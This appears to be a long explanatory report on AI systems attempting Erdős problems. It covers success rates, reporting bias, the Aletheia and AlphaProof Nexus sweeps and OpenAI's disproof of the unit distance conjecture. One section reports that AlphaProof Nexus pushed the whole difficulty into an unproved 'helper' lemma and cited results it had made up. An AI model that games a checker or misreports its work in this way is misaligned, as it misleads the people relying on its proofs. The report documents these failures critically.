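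The later paper, from May 2026, has eight authors, among them Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. Beyond #1196, it uses the method to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem, solve #1217 and prove a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that specialists had seen as unifying the area. Alexeev and colleagues say that GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of #1196 and #1217 in autonomous runs. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas. The human authors wrote and reviewed all the final proofs. The company Math Inc. used its own AI system to formalize a version of the #1196 proof in Lean.

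So other mathematicians could reuse the idea, which is a better sign of importance than the problem's age. However, the authors don't see how to apply it to Problem 143, a related question about sets of real numbers. Tao called the work a "nice achievement" but thought it too early to judge its long-term significance.

### Problem 119

Problem 119 is about an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. For any place on the circle, one can multiply together its distances to the first *n* points, and *Mₙ* is the largest product this can give. If the *n* points are evenly spaced, *Mₙ* is only 2, but no sequence can stay evenly spaced every time another point is added. Erdős asked how large *Mₙ* must become.

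Gerold Wagner proved in 1980 that *Mₙ* can't stay below a fixed limit. In 1991, József Beck proved that the largest of the first *N* values always exceeds *N* raised to some fixed positive power, according to the notes in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library. His paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* is more than forty pages long.

Erdős had also asked the stronger question of whether the average of the first *n* values must be that large for every large *n*. Beck's theorem doesn't settle this, because it allows a few enormous values among many small ones. The question still seemed open in January 2026, according to a copy of Bloom's entry on the website PrimeReboot. In July 2026, an AI argument of about one page went beyond Beck's paper.

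The difference in length is hard to interpret. A short proof may rely on a long one for its most difficult step, and so need those forty pages as well. If it doesn't, experts may have overlooked an easy route, as they did with #1196. Finding that route would still be an achievement, since mathematicians admire short arguments that specialists have missed. The clearest advantage of a one-page proof is that a specialist can check it in an afternoon.

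### What to check before believing an announcement

Most of what a reader needs to judge an announcement is in the comments under the problem on Bloom's site. The first thing to check is whether anyone has searched for an older solution, and who. A search by someone with KoishiChan's record is much stronger evidence than a model's report that it found nothing. Waiting also helps, since the 1977 paper on #333 surfaced after only a few hours.

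The next step is to compare the statement that the system proved with the question in Erdős's own paper. If the proof is in Lean, this means reading the theorem's statement and any definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Trying extreme values, such as *a* = *n* in Problem 728, is a good way to find loopholes. If the proof is unexpectedly easy, the statement deserves a closer look, though it may still be correct.

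Who checked the proof also matters. A second AI's approval in ordinary language is weak evidence that a proof is correct, and human readers miss errors too. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle turned into Lean. The authors noticed only afterwards that a rule in the draft, which was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, sometimes didn't. This puzzled them because the formal proof was already finished. When they translated it back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. The theorem was still proved, but ChatGPT's draft was wrong, so an announcement that credited ChatGPT alone would have been misleading.

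It also helps to check the conversation with the model and any hints people gave it. Price shared his conversation, which let others see how little he had supplied. But a published conversation may not show how the model found its main idea. The von Mangoldt function appears in GPT-5.4 Pro's answer to #1196 but not in the summary of its reasoning, so Tao couldn't tell where the idea had come from. Whoever announces a solution should also say how many other problems they tried, and how many times they tried this one.

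A problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty, as Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Readers can judge difficulty better by checking whether specialists had published partial results, as Lichtman had on #1196, and what those specialists think of the new proof.

It also matters who is making the claim and what they gain from it. Weil was promoting his own company's product. Barreto said around the time of the #1196 proof that he would soon join OpenAI's science team. That doesn't make his claims wrong, and he had quickly admitted the mistake over #333, but his move to OpenAI is a good reason to give more weight to Lichtman, who had spent years on the problem and had watched a chatbot finish it.

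## Sweeps over the whole list and the missing denominator

To know how good an AI system is at Erdős problems, we need to know how many it solved and how many it tried. Announcements usually leave out the number tried, which is the denominator, because hardly anyone announces a failure.

Terence Tao and other volunteers collected the successes in a public register, which is more useful than scattered posts but still has no denominator. A few research groups ran AI over hundreds of problems and reported the failures too. The models of late 2025 and early 2026 succeeded on roughly 1% to 3% of the problems.

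### Tao's register of AI contributions

Tao set up the register, a wiki on the code-sharing site GitHub, after OpenAI's false alarm of October 2025 drew attention to Bloom's list. The editors sort entries by what the AI did. If the AI worked with little human help, the category also depends on whether anybody knows of a comparable published result.

The editors have stopped updating the page, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, counts the problems in each category.

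| Category | What the AI did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Worked with little human help, and nobody has found a comparable published result | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Worked with little human help, but somebody later found a comparable published result | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Worked with little human help, and people already knew of a comparable published result | 37 |
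| Human–AI collaboration | Worked with people who made a significant contribution | 116 |
| Literature search | Looked for earlier or related work | 77 |
| Formalization | Put a proof or result into a formal language | 184 |
| Rewriting | Helped with the writing | 9 |
| Computation | Helped with calculations | 3 |

These figures can't be added up, because one problem can appear in several categories. The largest category is formalization, where the AI may be translating a proof that somebody else found. A headline saying that AI solved a problem by itself, with no earlier solution, could refer only to the 57 in the first row. That 57 isn't a count of solved problems, since the register mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. An entry also no longer belongs in the first row if somebody finds an old paper with the same result.

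The Decoder summarises several warnings that Tao attached to the register. He cautions that the "open" label is unreliable, that failures go unreported, and that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Dividing the 57 by the 650 or so open problems therefore wouldn't give a meaningful success rate. The register also doesn't record how many systems tried the other problems, or how often.

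### Why the most autonomous solutions looked easy

By January 2026 the register had enough entries for Tao to see that solutions tended to be easier or less original when AI did more of the work. When AI worked alone, it mostly found short proofs that used a standard technique, and in many cases people then found a very similar published result. It also improved existing arguments, for instance by turning a partial solution into a full one.

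Moderately complicated new solutions took a lot of interaction between people and AI, and the AI supplied crucial calculations or proofs of key steps. People did most of the work on the hardest papers, and AI helped with secondary tasks such as code and references.

Part of this pattern comes from how people use the tools. A fully automatic run takes little human time, so people can try it on all the little-studied problems, which include many of the easy ones. Tao called this partly a selection effect, according to The Decoder.

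People are also more likely to step in when the model gets stuck. If a model can solve a problem alone, nobody needs to collaborate with it, however hard the problem is for humans. We should expect some trade-off between autonomy and difficulty even if the models become much better. The difficulty of the problems that models solve alone is a more useful sign of progress. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of #1196, three months later, differed from the autonomous solutions Tao described in January because specialists had tried that problem and got stuck.

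### What happens to the failures

Tao (2026) wrote in a Mastodon post on 17 January that people and companies have little incentive to report when an AI tool makes no progress on an open problem, and that fewer people share such reports. He called this reporting bias one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed.

Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for documenting attempts whether or not they worked. From their records, he estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". He added that with over 600 problems open, this rate still gives an impressively large set of contributions. But these were overwhelmingly on the easier problems, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

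Ivanisvili and Seven's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, also shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. There, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution. Reviewers can then label the attempt "incorrect", "trivial", "known" or "technicality" (it answers the problem as worded but not as intended). They use "accepted" only for a solution that someone has verified. The site takes attempts only from the most advanced models, so a typical AI system would presumably do worse.

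Published papers alone, by contrast, could give the impression that mathematicians with AI solve most of the open problems they try. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers in which AI played a substantial part and finds 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 510 (71%) count as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

Reporting bias must account for a large part of the gap between 71% and 2%, since few mathematicians publish a paper about failing to prove something with a chatbot. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the papers cover different problems, which their authors could choose to suit their own skills, and in many cases people probably did much of the work.

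### Google DeepMind's run over 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of failure in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran an AI system called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Google DeepMind built Aletheia on its Gemini Deep Think model, with an AI checker that judges solutions written in ordinary language. Human mathematicians marked the answers the checker passed, and specialists then examined the most promising ones.

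| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that the AI checker passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new solutions to the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

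The AI checker was unreliable. Of the 200 answers that it passed and people could mark, 137 were fundamentally wrong. It may also have rejected correct answers, but the team couldn't check this because it didn't have enough people to evaluate Aletheia's output on every problem. The figures in the table therefore show what the whole process found, and Aletheia may have solved a few more problems without anyone noticing.

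Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers did not address the intended question. In most of them, a technical term had more than one valid meaning and Aletheia used the wrong one, partly because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Better instructions might have prevented some of these errors. Other problems had wording errors that came from the website or from Erdős himself. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that Bloom had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated it there.

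Aletheia found a published solution in five of the 13 remaining cases. One was #333, the problem that Barreto mistakenly announced as solved on Christmas Day, more than two weeks after the run ended. In three more cases, Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one in the literature. Feng and colleagues found no sign of direct copying in its reasoning logs, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit.

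The five apparently new results were full solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 and solutions to parts of Problems 654, 935 and 1040. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they sorted out what was already in the literature. Checking for earlier solutions took them longer than checking the proofs. They describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

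Later sources disagree about the count. Jiang and colleagues still give five new solutions and eight from the literature, while *LeanMarathon* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported four autonomous solutions.

Problem 281, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, shows why such counts are hard to settle. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues list the solution as autonomous but also say it turned out to be redundant with the literature. Both descriptions are defensible, because earlier proofs existed but Tao judged the AI's proof "rather different".

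Jiang and colleagues object to treating 13 out of 700 as a proof rate, because it mixes new proofs with old papers the system found. The 0.7% for new results is closer to what most people mean by solving an open problem. But its denominator is also flawed, since at least eight of the 700 problems weren't really open.

### Obscure problems and difficult ones

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". They thought that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. The team's experts judged that none of the five new results was enough for a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

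Some cases strongly support this view. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aletheia solved Problem 652 by reducing it directly to published results.

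The best candidate for a more interesting result was #1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The question is whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational when *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … is a sequence of whole numbers that grows extremely fast. Aletheia proved that it must. Feng and colleagues call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. They found related earlier work but no full solution. People and AI later extended the result into a research paper.

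Feng and colleagues had an incentive to make their employer's system sound impressive, so their modest conclusion is more convincing than praise would have been. But it covers only the problems Aletheia resolved. Nearly 690 others remained, and the sweep can't show whether those are hard, obscure or both. It is also easier to call a problem simple after seeing the solution.

They go too far when they call it "highly plausible" that humans had already found all the new AI solutions and hadn't thought them worth publishing. This may be true of some solutions, but the broader claim would be almost impossible to disprove, since someone could have found any of them and never published it.

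### Nine of 353 formal statements

In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported a sweep that avoided wrong proofs by requiring every proof to be in Lean (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The team's system, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library and solved nine, or 2.5%.

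The system starts with a Lean file that has a gap where the proof should be. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an attempt, Lean reports any errors, and the model revises it. The full version of the system runs ten such provers at once and lets them build on each other's unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these unfinished proofs by how promising they look. The provers can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, an earlier system that DeepMind trained on competition-style mathematics. The search stopped if there was no proof after 3,000 rounds.

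Experts checked that each of the nine Lean statements matched the original conjecture, and sometimes the first version didn't. Problem 125 is about all the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a lasting share of all whole numbers. Density has several technical definitions, and the system found a proof for one that the experts hadn't intended. They corrected the statement, and the system solved that too, by showing that the share sometimes drops as close to zero as one likes.

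Tsoukalas and colleagues say in their abstract that they resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems", but these are nine statements from seven numbered problems. Two are parts of #12 and two are parts of #741. The statements for #26 and #138 are variants of the main problems, and Erdős never posed the variant of #26. The other three statements are for #125, #152 and #846.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 statements in the denominator also include parts and variants, and that they were simply the ones volunteers had put into Lean by then. The 2.5% is a success rate for that collection. The rate for the Erdős problems as a whole could be higher or lower.

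The nine also don't all fit the theory that AI solves only problems people have ignored. Part (i) of #12 is to find an infinite set of whole numbers, not too sparse, in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Erdős and András Sárközy posed it in 1970, and Tsoukalas and colleagues cite three later papers on it, so people had clearly worked on it, though not a great deal.

In a random sample of unsolved problems, the system often failed by moving the whole difficulty into a "helper" lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and then left the lemma unproved. Telling it not to do this didn't work. In other attempts, it relied on results it had made up and claimed were in the literature. A hurried reader could miss either flaw in a proof written in ordinary language, but Lean rejects both.

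### The price of a success

The running cost was a few hundred dollars for each problem solved, a figure The Decoder included in the headline of *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Tsoukalas and colleagues state that the main omission from this figure is the cost of running the system on the other 344 statements. In their comparison of different versions of the system, the figure also excludes AlphaProof's share of the cost, about $60 per problem.

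Suppose every attempt, successful or not, cost $300. The sweep would then have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The true figure may well be higher, since failed searches run to the limit and successful ones stop early. That might still be a good price for a new theorem, but it's far more than a few hundred dollars.

Counting only the cost of successes can also hide how unreliable a system is. *h1* (2026) describes another proving agent and counts costs the same way so that they can be compared with those of AlphaProof Nexus. All 16 of the agent's runs on #125 ended in errors because Lean timed out. With no successes, the cost for that problem is undefined, even though the runs cost money.

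Tsoukalas and colleagues later tested a much simpler version of their system, which only alternates between Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine statements, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that the full system's extra components weren't essential for those nine. They didn't run the simple version on the other 344, so we don't know its success rate on the whole collection or whether it would have solved some that the full system missed.

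### How a 2% success rate fills the news

A system that fails 98% of the time can still produce a steady run of headlines if it has enough problems to try. Suppose 640 problems are open, about the number on Bloom's list in September 2025. A new model comes out every three months, somebody runs it on every problem still open, and each sweep solves the same small share of them. Nobody adds new problems, and the solvers announce their results one at a time.

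| Share solved in each sweep | Solved in the first sweep | Solved after four sweeps | Average time between announcements | Still open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 25 | 2 weeks | 615 |
| 2% | 13 | 50 | 1 week | 590 |
| 3% | 19 | 73 | 5 days | 567 |

At 2%, a newspaper could report a newly solved Erdős problem every week for a year, and 92% of the list would still be open. Readers who saw only the headlines could not tell whether AI was about to finish the list. The rate of headlines doesn't help much either, because it also depends on how many people are trying and how they space out their announcements.

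The example shows that frequent headlines don't require a high success rate, but not that the rate has stayed low. Willems counted 177 problems that moved from open to solved between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, more than twice the number in the 3% row. AI didn't solve all of them, but small percentages from separate efforts clearly add up.

Success rates also depend heavily on the problems and the model. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). It proved 44 of them, or 9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports a test of newer models on the same conjectures a few months later. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%, GPT-5.5 26% and Claude Opus 4.8 30%.

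Some of the 44 earlier proofs were already public by then, so the newer models could have seen them. But even if Claude Opus 4.8 had copied all 44, they would account for less than a third of its successes. Tao's "percentage point or two" was a fair estimate in January 2026 but no longer describes current models.

A published denominator doesn't always give a usable rate, either. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, mostly from a model it hadn't made public. Jiang and colleagues report that the company posed about 4,000 problems and that the catalogue held 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The ratio of groups to problems, about 9%, isn't a reliable success rate, because one group can contain several results, along with their consequences and alternative proofs, and OpenAI selected and combined the outputs before publishing them.

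A low success rate on open problems is also harder to interpret than a low exam mark, because some Erdős problems may be too hard for anyone alive. We have no human score to compare with Aletheia's, because nobody has given a mathematician the same 700 problems and a week to work on them, which would allow less than 15 minutes per problem even without sleep.

### Fifty years open

Tao warns in his register that many of the easier problems never got serious study, so a problem's age doesn't mean that it "resisted all human efforts" for that long. News reports often mention the age as if it showed how hard people had worked on the problem.

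Hours of work would be a better measure than years open. Imagine two problems posed in 1976. Five specialists each spent six months on the first, which is about 5,000 hours at forty hours a week. Five people each spent a single afternoon on the second, which is about 20 hours. Both problems have been open for fifty years, but the first has had about 250 times as much work.

Nobody keeps records of the effort spent on each problem, so it has to be estimated from other evidence. A good first measure is the number of papers that try to solve a problem or prove part of it. By this measure, part (i) of #12 had some attention, and #1196 much more. Erdős's prizes and the comments on Bloom's site give further clues, and specialists could say how long they spent on a problem.

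Another clue is how quickly people solve a problem once they notice it. Before many people tried AI on the list, five or six problems a month were already moving from open to solved. Unless nearly all of those were old solutions that had been rediscovered, people could also find easy problems on the list once Bloom had published it. If a human expert can match an AI proof within days, as Pomerance did for #728, the problem probably hadn't had much expert attention, though knowing that a proof exists helps a lot.

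All these methods probably underestimate human effort, because mathematicians have a reporting bias too. Someone who spends a summer on an Erdős problem and gets nowhere usually has nothing to publish. Sawhney and Sellke mention in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved. Little of that work would show up in a count of papers, so there may have been more failed attempts at a problem with no literature than anyone knows.

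## Solutions to famous problems and the judgement of experts

Mathematicians are known to have tried to solve at least one problem on Bloom's list. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is Problem 90. Nine mathematicians outside the company wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter version of the argument followed by a comment from each of them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had heard Erdős bring up the problem in several lectures, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

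### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point inside it has four neighbours and each pair uses two points.

A tighter grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/√5, a move of one step across and two steps up has length exactly 1, because 1² + 2² = 5. There are eight such moves, since each part can go in either direction and the longer part can be across instead of up. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, counts 1,848 unit pairs in a 23-by-23 grid with this spacing. The same grid with a spacing of 1 has only 1,012.

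The number 65 is even better than 5, because it is a sum of two squares in two different ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²), so a spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen moves. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in as many ways as possible. If *u*(*n*) is the largest possible number of unit pairs and ^ means "to the power of", he showed that for some positive constant *c*

*u*(*n*) ≥ *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

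The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero very slowly as *n* grows. It is about *c*/5.4 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰ and *c*/7.7 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, or in symbols

*u*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for something that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. So if anyone names a fixed number δ above zero, however tiny, *u*(*n*) should fall below *n*^(1 + δ) once *n* is large enough.

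Mathematicians could prove only a much weaker bound. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so any two points share at most two unit neighbours. Erdős used this to show that *u*(*n*) is at most a fixed multiple of *n*^(3/2). In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, which is still the best known.

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by proving that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit pairs. Erdős's original question is still open, since the true exponent could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to 4/3. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the conjecture in 1982 and $500 by 1995, so Bloom counts it as a $500 problem.

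### A grid with more dimensions

The proof begins by treating points on the sheet as complex numbers. Erdős's grid points are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1. One such difference is (3 + 4*i*)/5, since 3² + 4² = 5². It comes from factoring 5 as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and dividing the first factor by the second.

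Algebraic number theory studies larger number systems, called number fields, that may include √5 or √13 as well as *i*. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members, which is two for *a* + *bi* and four if the field also includes √5. In fields of high degree, a prime such as 101 can split into many factors, which come in mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives a candidate for a number of size 1, just as 2 + *i* did. With *f* pairs there are 2^*f* choices, and using higher powers of the factors gives more.

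Some of these choices fail, because a combination of factors may not correspond to an actual number in the field. A quantity called the class number limits how many fail. In most sequences of fields, the class number would grow too fast for the proof to guarantee enough successes. The model therefore used class field towers, which are infinite sequences of ever larger fields in which the class number grows slowly enough. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist.

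The points of a whole field of high degree would crowd together everywhere if plotted directly on a sheet. The proof therefore arranges them as a regular grid in a space with 2*f* dimensions, takes the points in a limited region, and flattens that region onto the sheet. No two of these points land in the same place, and the special differences still have length 1.

The number of points and the number of unit neighbours per point now both grow exponentially with *f*. If, to use invented figures, there are 1,000,000^*f* points and each has 2^*f* unit neighbours, then each point in a set of *n* points has about *n*^0.05 neighbours, however large *f* becomes. Erdős thought that growth by a fixed power of *n* was impossible. The number theorist Arul Shankar points out that Erdős had in effect kept one field and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes and changed the field.

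### What people did with the proof

The model's proof did not give a value for δ. Alon and colleagues simplified the argument and found that δ could be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that value, doubling the guaranteed number of unit neighbours per point would mean multiplying the number of points by a number with about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, then sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and got δ above 0.014, which reduces the multiplier to about 2 × 10²¹.

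Sawin's formula left the choice of some whole numbers open, and other people quickly searched for better ones. Michael Emmerich, a computer scientist who says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, improved the result slightly with a search that took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

| Source of the bound | δ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | above 0, not calculated |
| Alon and colleagues | about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
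| Sawin | 0.0141 |
| Emmerich | 0.0152 |
| Emmerich and Cordella | 0.031 |
| Contributors to the forum MathOverflow, June 2026 | above 0.036 |
| Limit set by the 1984 upper bound | 0.333 |

Emmerich passes on the MathOverflow figure without having verified it, and some of the later improvements may also change Sawin's conditions.

A better sign of the proof's importance is that it helped with a different problem within days. Erdős conjectured that if you add every pair of numbers in a large set, and then multiply every pair, at least one of the two counts of different results must be nearly as big as the square of the set's size. For example, if a number can be paired with itself, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) built counterexamples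 from number fields of high degree. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's result inspired them to try this, but that people had almost all the ideas. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma. AI contributed more to a July result about points and lines. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that improved the exponent to 2/3, the best possible. The author had planned to use high-degree fields to reach 4/5.

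### Why nobody had found it

Obscurity can't explain this result, although Feng and colleagues had said it was why Aletheia's problems were open. Bloom's entry for the unit distance problem lists 14 places where Erdős wrote about it, and a standard reference book calls it possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry. On 16 April 2026, Bloom had put it on his list of top ten Erdős problems. He wrote the list because some people had concluded from earlier AI successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody tried.

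A milder form of the explanation does fit. The conjecture was famous, but people had spent far less time trying to disprove it than trying to prove it. Erdős always believed it, and Bloom thinks most people therefore spent their time looking for a proof. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, had thought about the problem a little, but it had never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

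Even someone looking for a counterexample had good reason to give up on number fields. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and take more and more points from it. Any such field gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so there is no obvious reason to expect a sequence of ever larger fields to do better. To find the counterexample, a mathematician would also have needed to know class field theory, which few geometers do.

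Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same group would have found the counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and spent as much time on it as they spent on the AI's proof. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had thought of using fields of increasing degree, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions take a lot of time and often don't work. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His failure is some evidence against Wood's view, though one person's brief attempt is a weak test of what nine could do together.

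Wood also criticises the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work. The method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Nobody had applied these ideas to unit distances, so the model was not copying a solution in the way that Block's chess player Jones copied moves. But it had more earlier work to draw on than its paper acknowledged.

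### What the nine thought of it

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the paper without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what might come later.

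Several of the experts were less impressed than they would have been by a proof that Erdős was right. Bloom's surprise faded a little when he learnt that the result was a counterexample, and a bit more when he saw that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, extension of Erdős's grid. He gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether it had taught mathematicians anything about geometry. It showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, agreed that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

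Gowers had misheard the news at first and came away from a call with Bubeck believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. The next morning, he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He doesn't claim that this is what happened.

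Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", and a later one, which Sawin supplied, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short. He thinks it would be shorter than the set for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances *n* points can have, but he admits that he is "speculating wildly".

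Gowers notes that an expert can replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possibilities, so ten bits of hints save at most about a thousand attempts. By this measure, a system that can make a thousand attempts can do without ten bits of insight, so how clever a model looks depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. But Gowers does not expect AI's current limit to last, and he bets that it will soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than expected.

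How much weight these opinions deserve depends on the question. Alon and colleagues published a complete version of the proof that other number theorists can check, so its correctness doesn't rest on opinion alone. Alon and Bloom are excellent judges of the result's importance to geometry, while Shankar and Wood had never come across the problem before. Mathematicians have no special record of predicting what AI will do next. Bloom had expected AI to eventually make progress on a couple of his top ten problems, and was surprised when it solved one about a month later.

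OpenAI was also involved in the reviews. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the company gave the mathematicians early access and published their reactions. Scientific American describes the companion paper as "solicited by OpenAI". Tsimerman has since joined the company, a move he announced in July on the day he received the Fields Medal, according to Quanta Magazine. None of this is a good reason to think the nine were insincere, and their paper includes criticism that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. The more serious bias is that OpenAI sought comments from nine leading mathematicians on a success, when no one asks them about the failures.

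### The attempts behind the proof

Wood similarly writes in her comment that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong, and that people can easily draw the wrong conclusions without this context.

In its announcement, OpenAI says it used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but doesn't say how many there were, which ones they were, or how the model did on the rest. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI tool. That rules out a long exchange with a mathematician, but it doesn't show how many other attempts the model made.

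OpenAI did release an abridged version of the model's reasoning. According to Shankar, most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. OpenAI also published a chart of how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. The company did these runs after verifying the first proof, so, like Arb's reruns of #1196, they help show whether the success was a fluke. They don't show how many problems were in the collection, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

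*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) has since reported a partial replication by another group, using a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries failed attempts and partial results from one round to the next. Without internet access, the system wrote a 22-page draft in 15 rounds, using towers of number fields in much the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available before OpenAI's announcement, so it is unlikely to have learnt the proof in training. The result suggests that more than one company's models could have found the idea. But the people who ran the test knew that a counterexample existed, and if they asked the system for one, they gave it the first of Gowers's hints.

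### The August and October releases

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra. Three of them were solutions to Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI chose which successes to announce, and without the number of problems attempted, these ten don't show how often the model succeeds.

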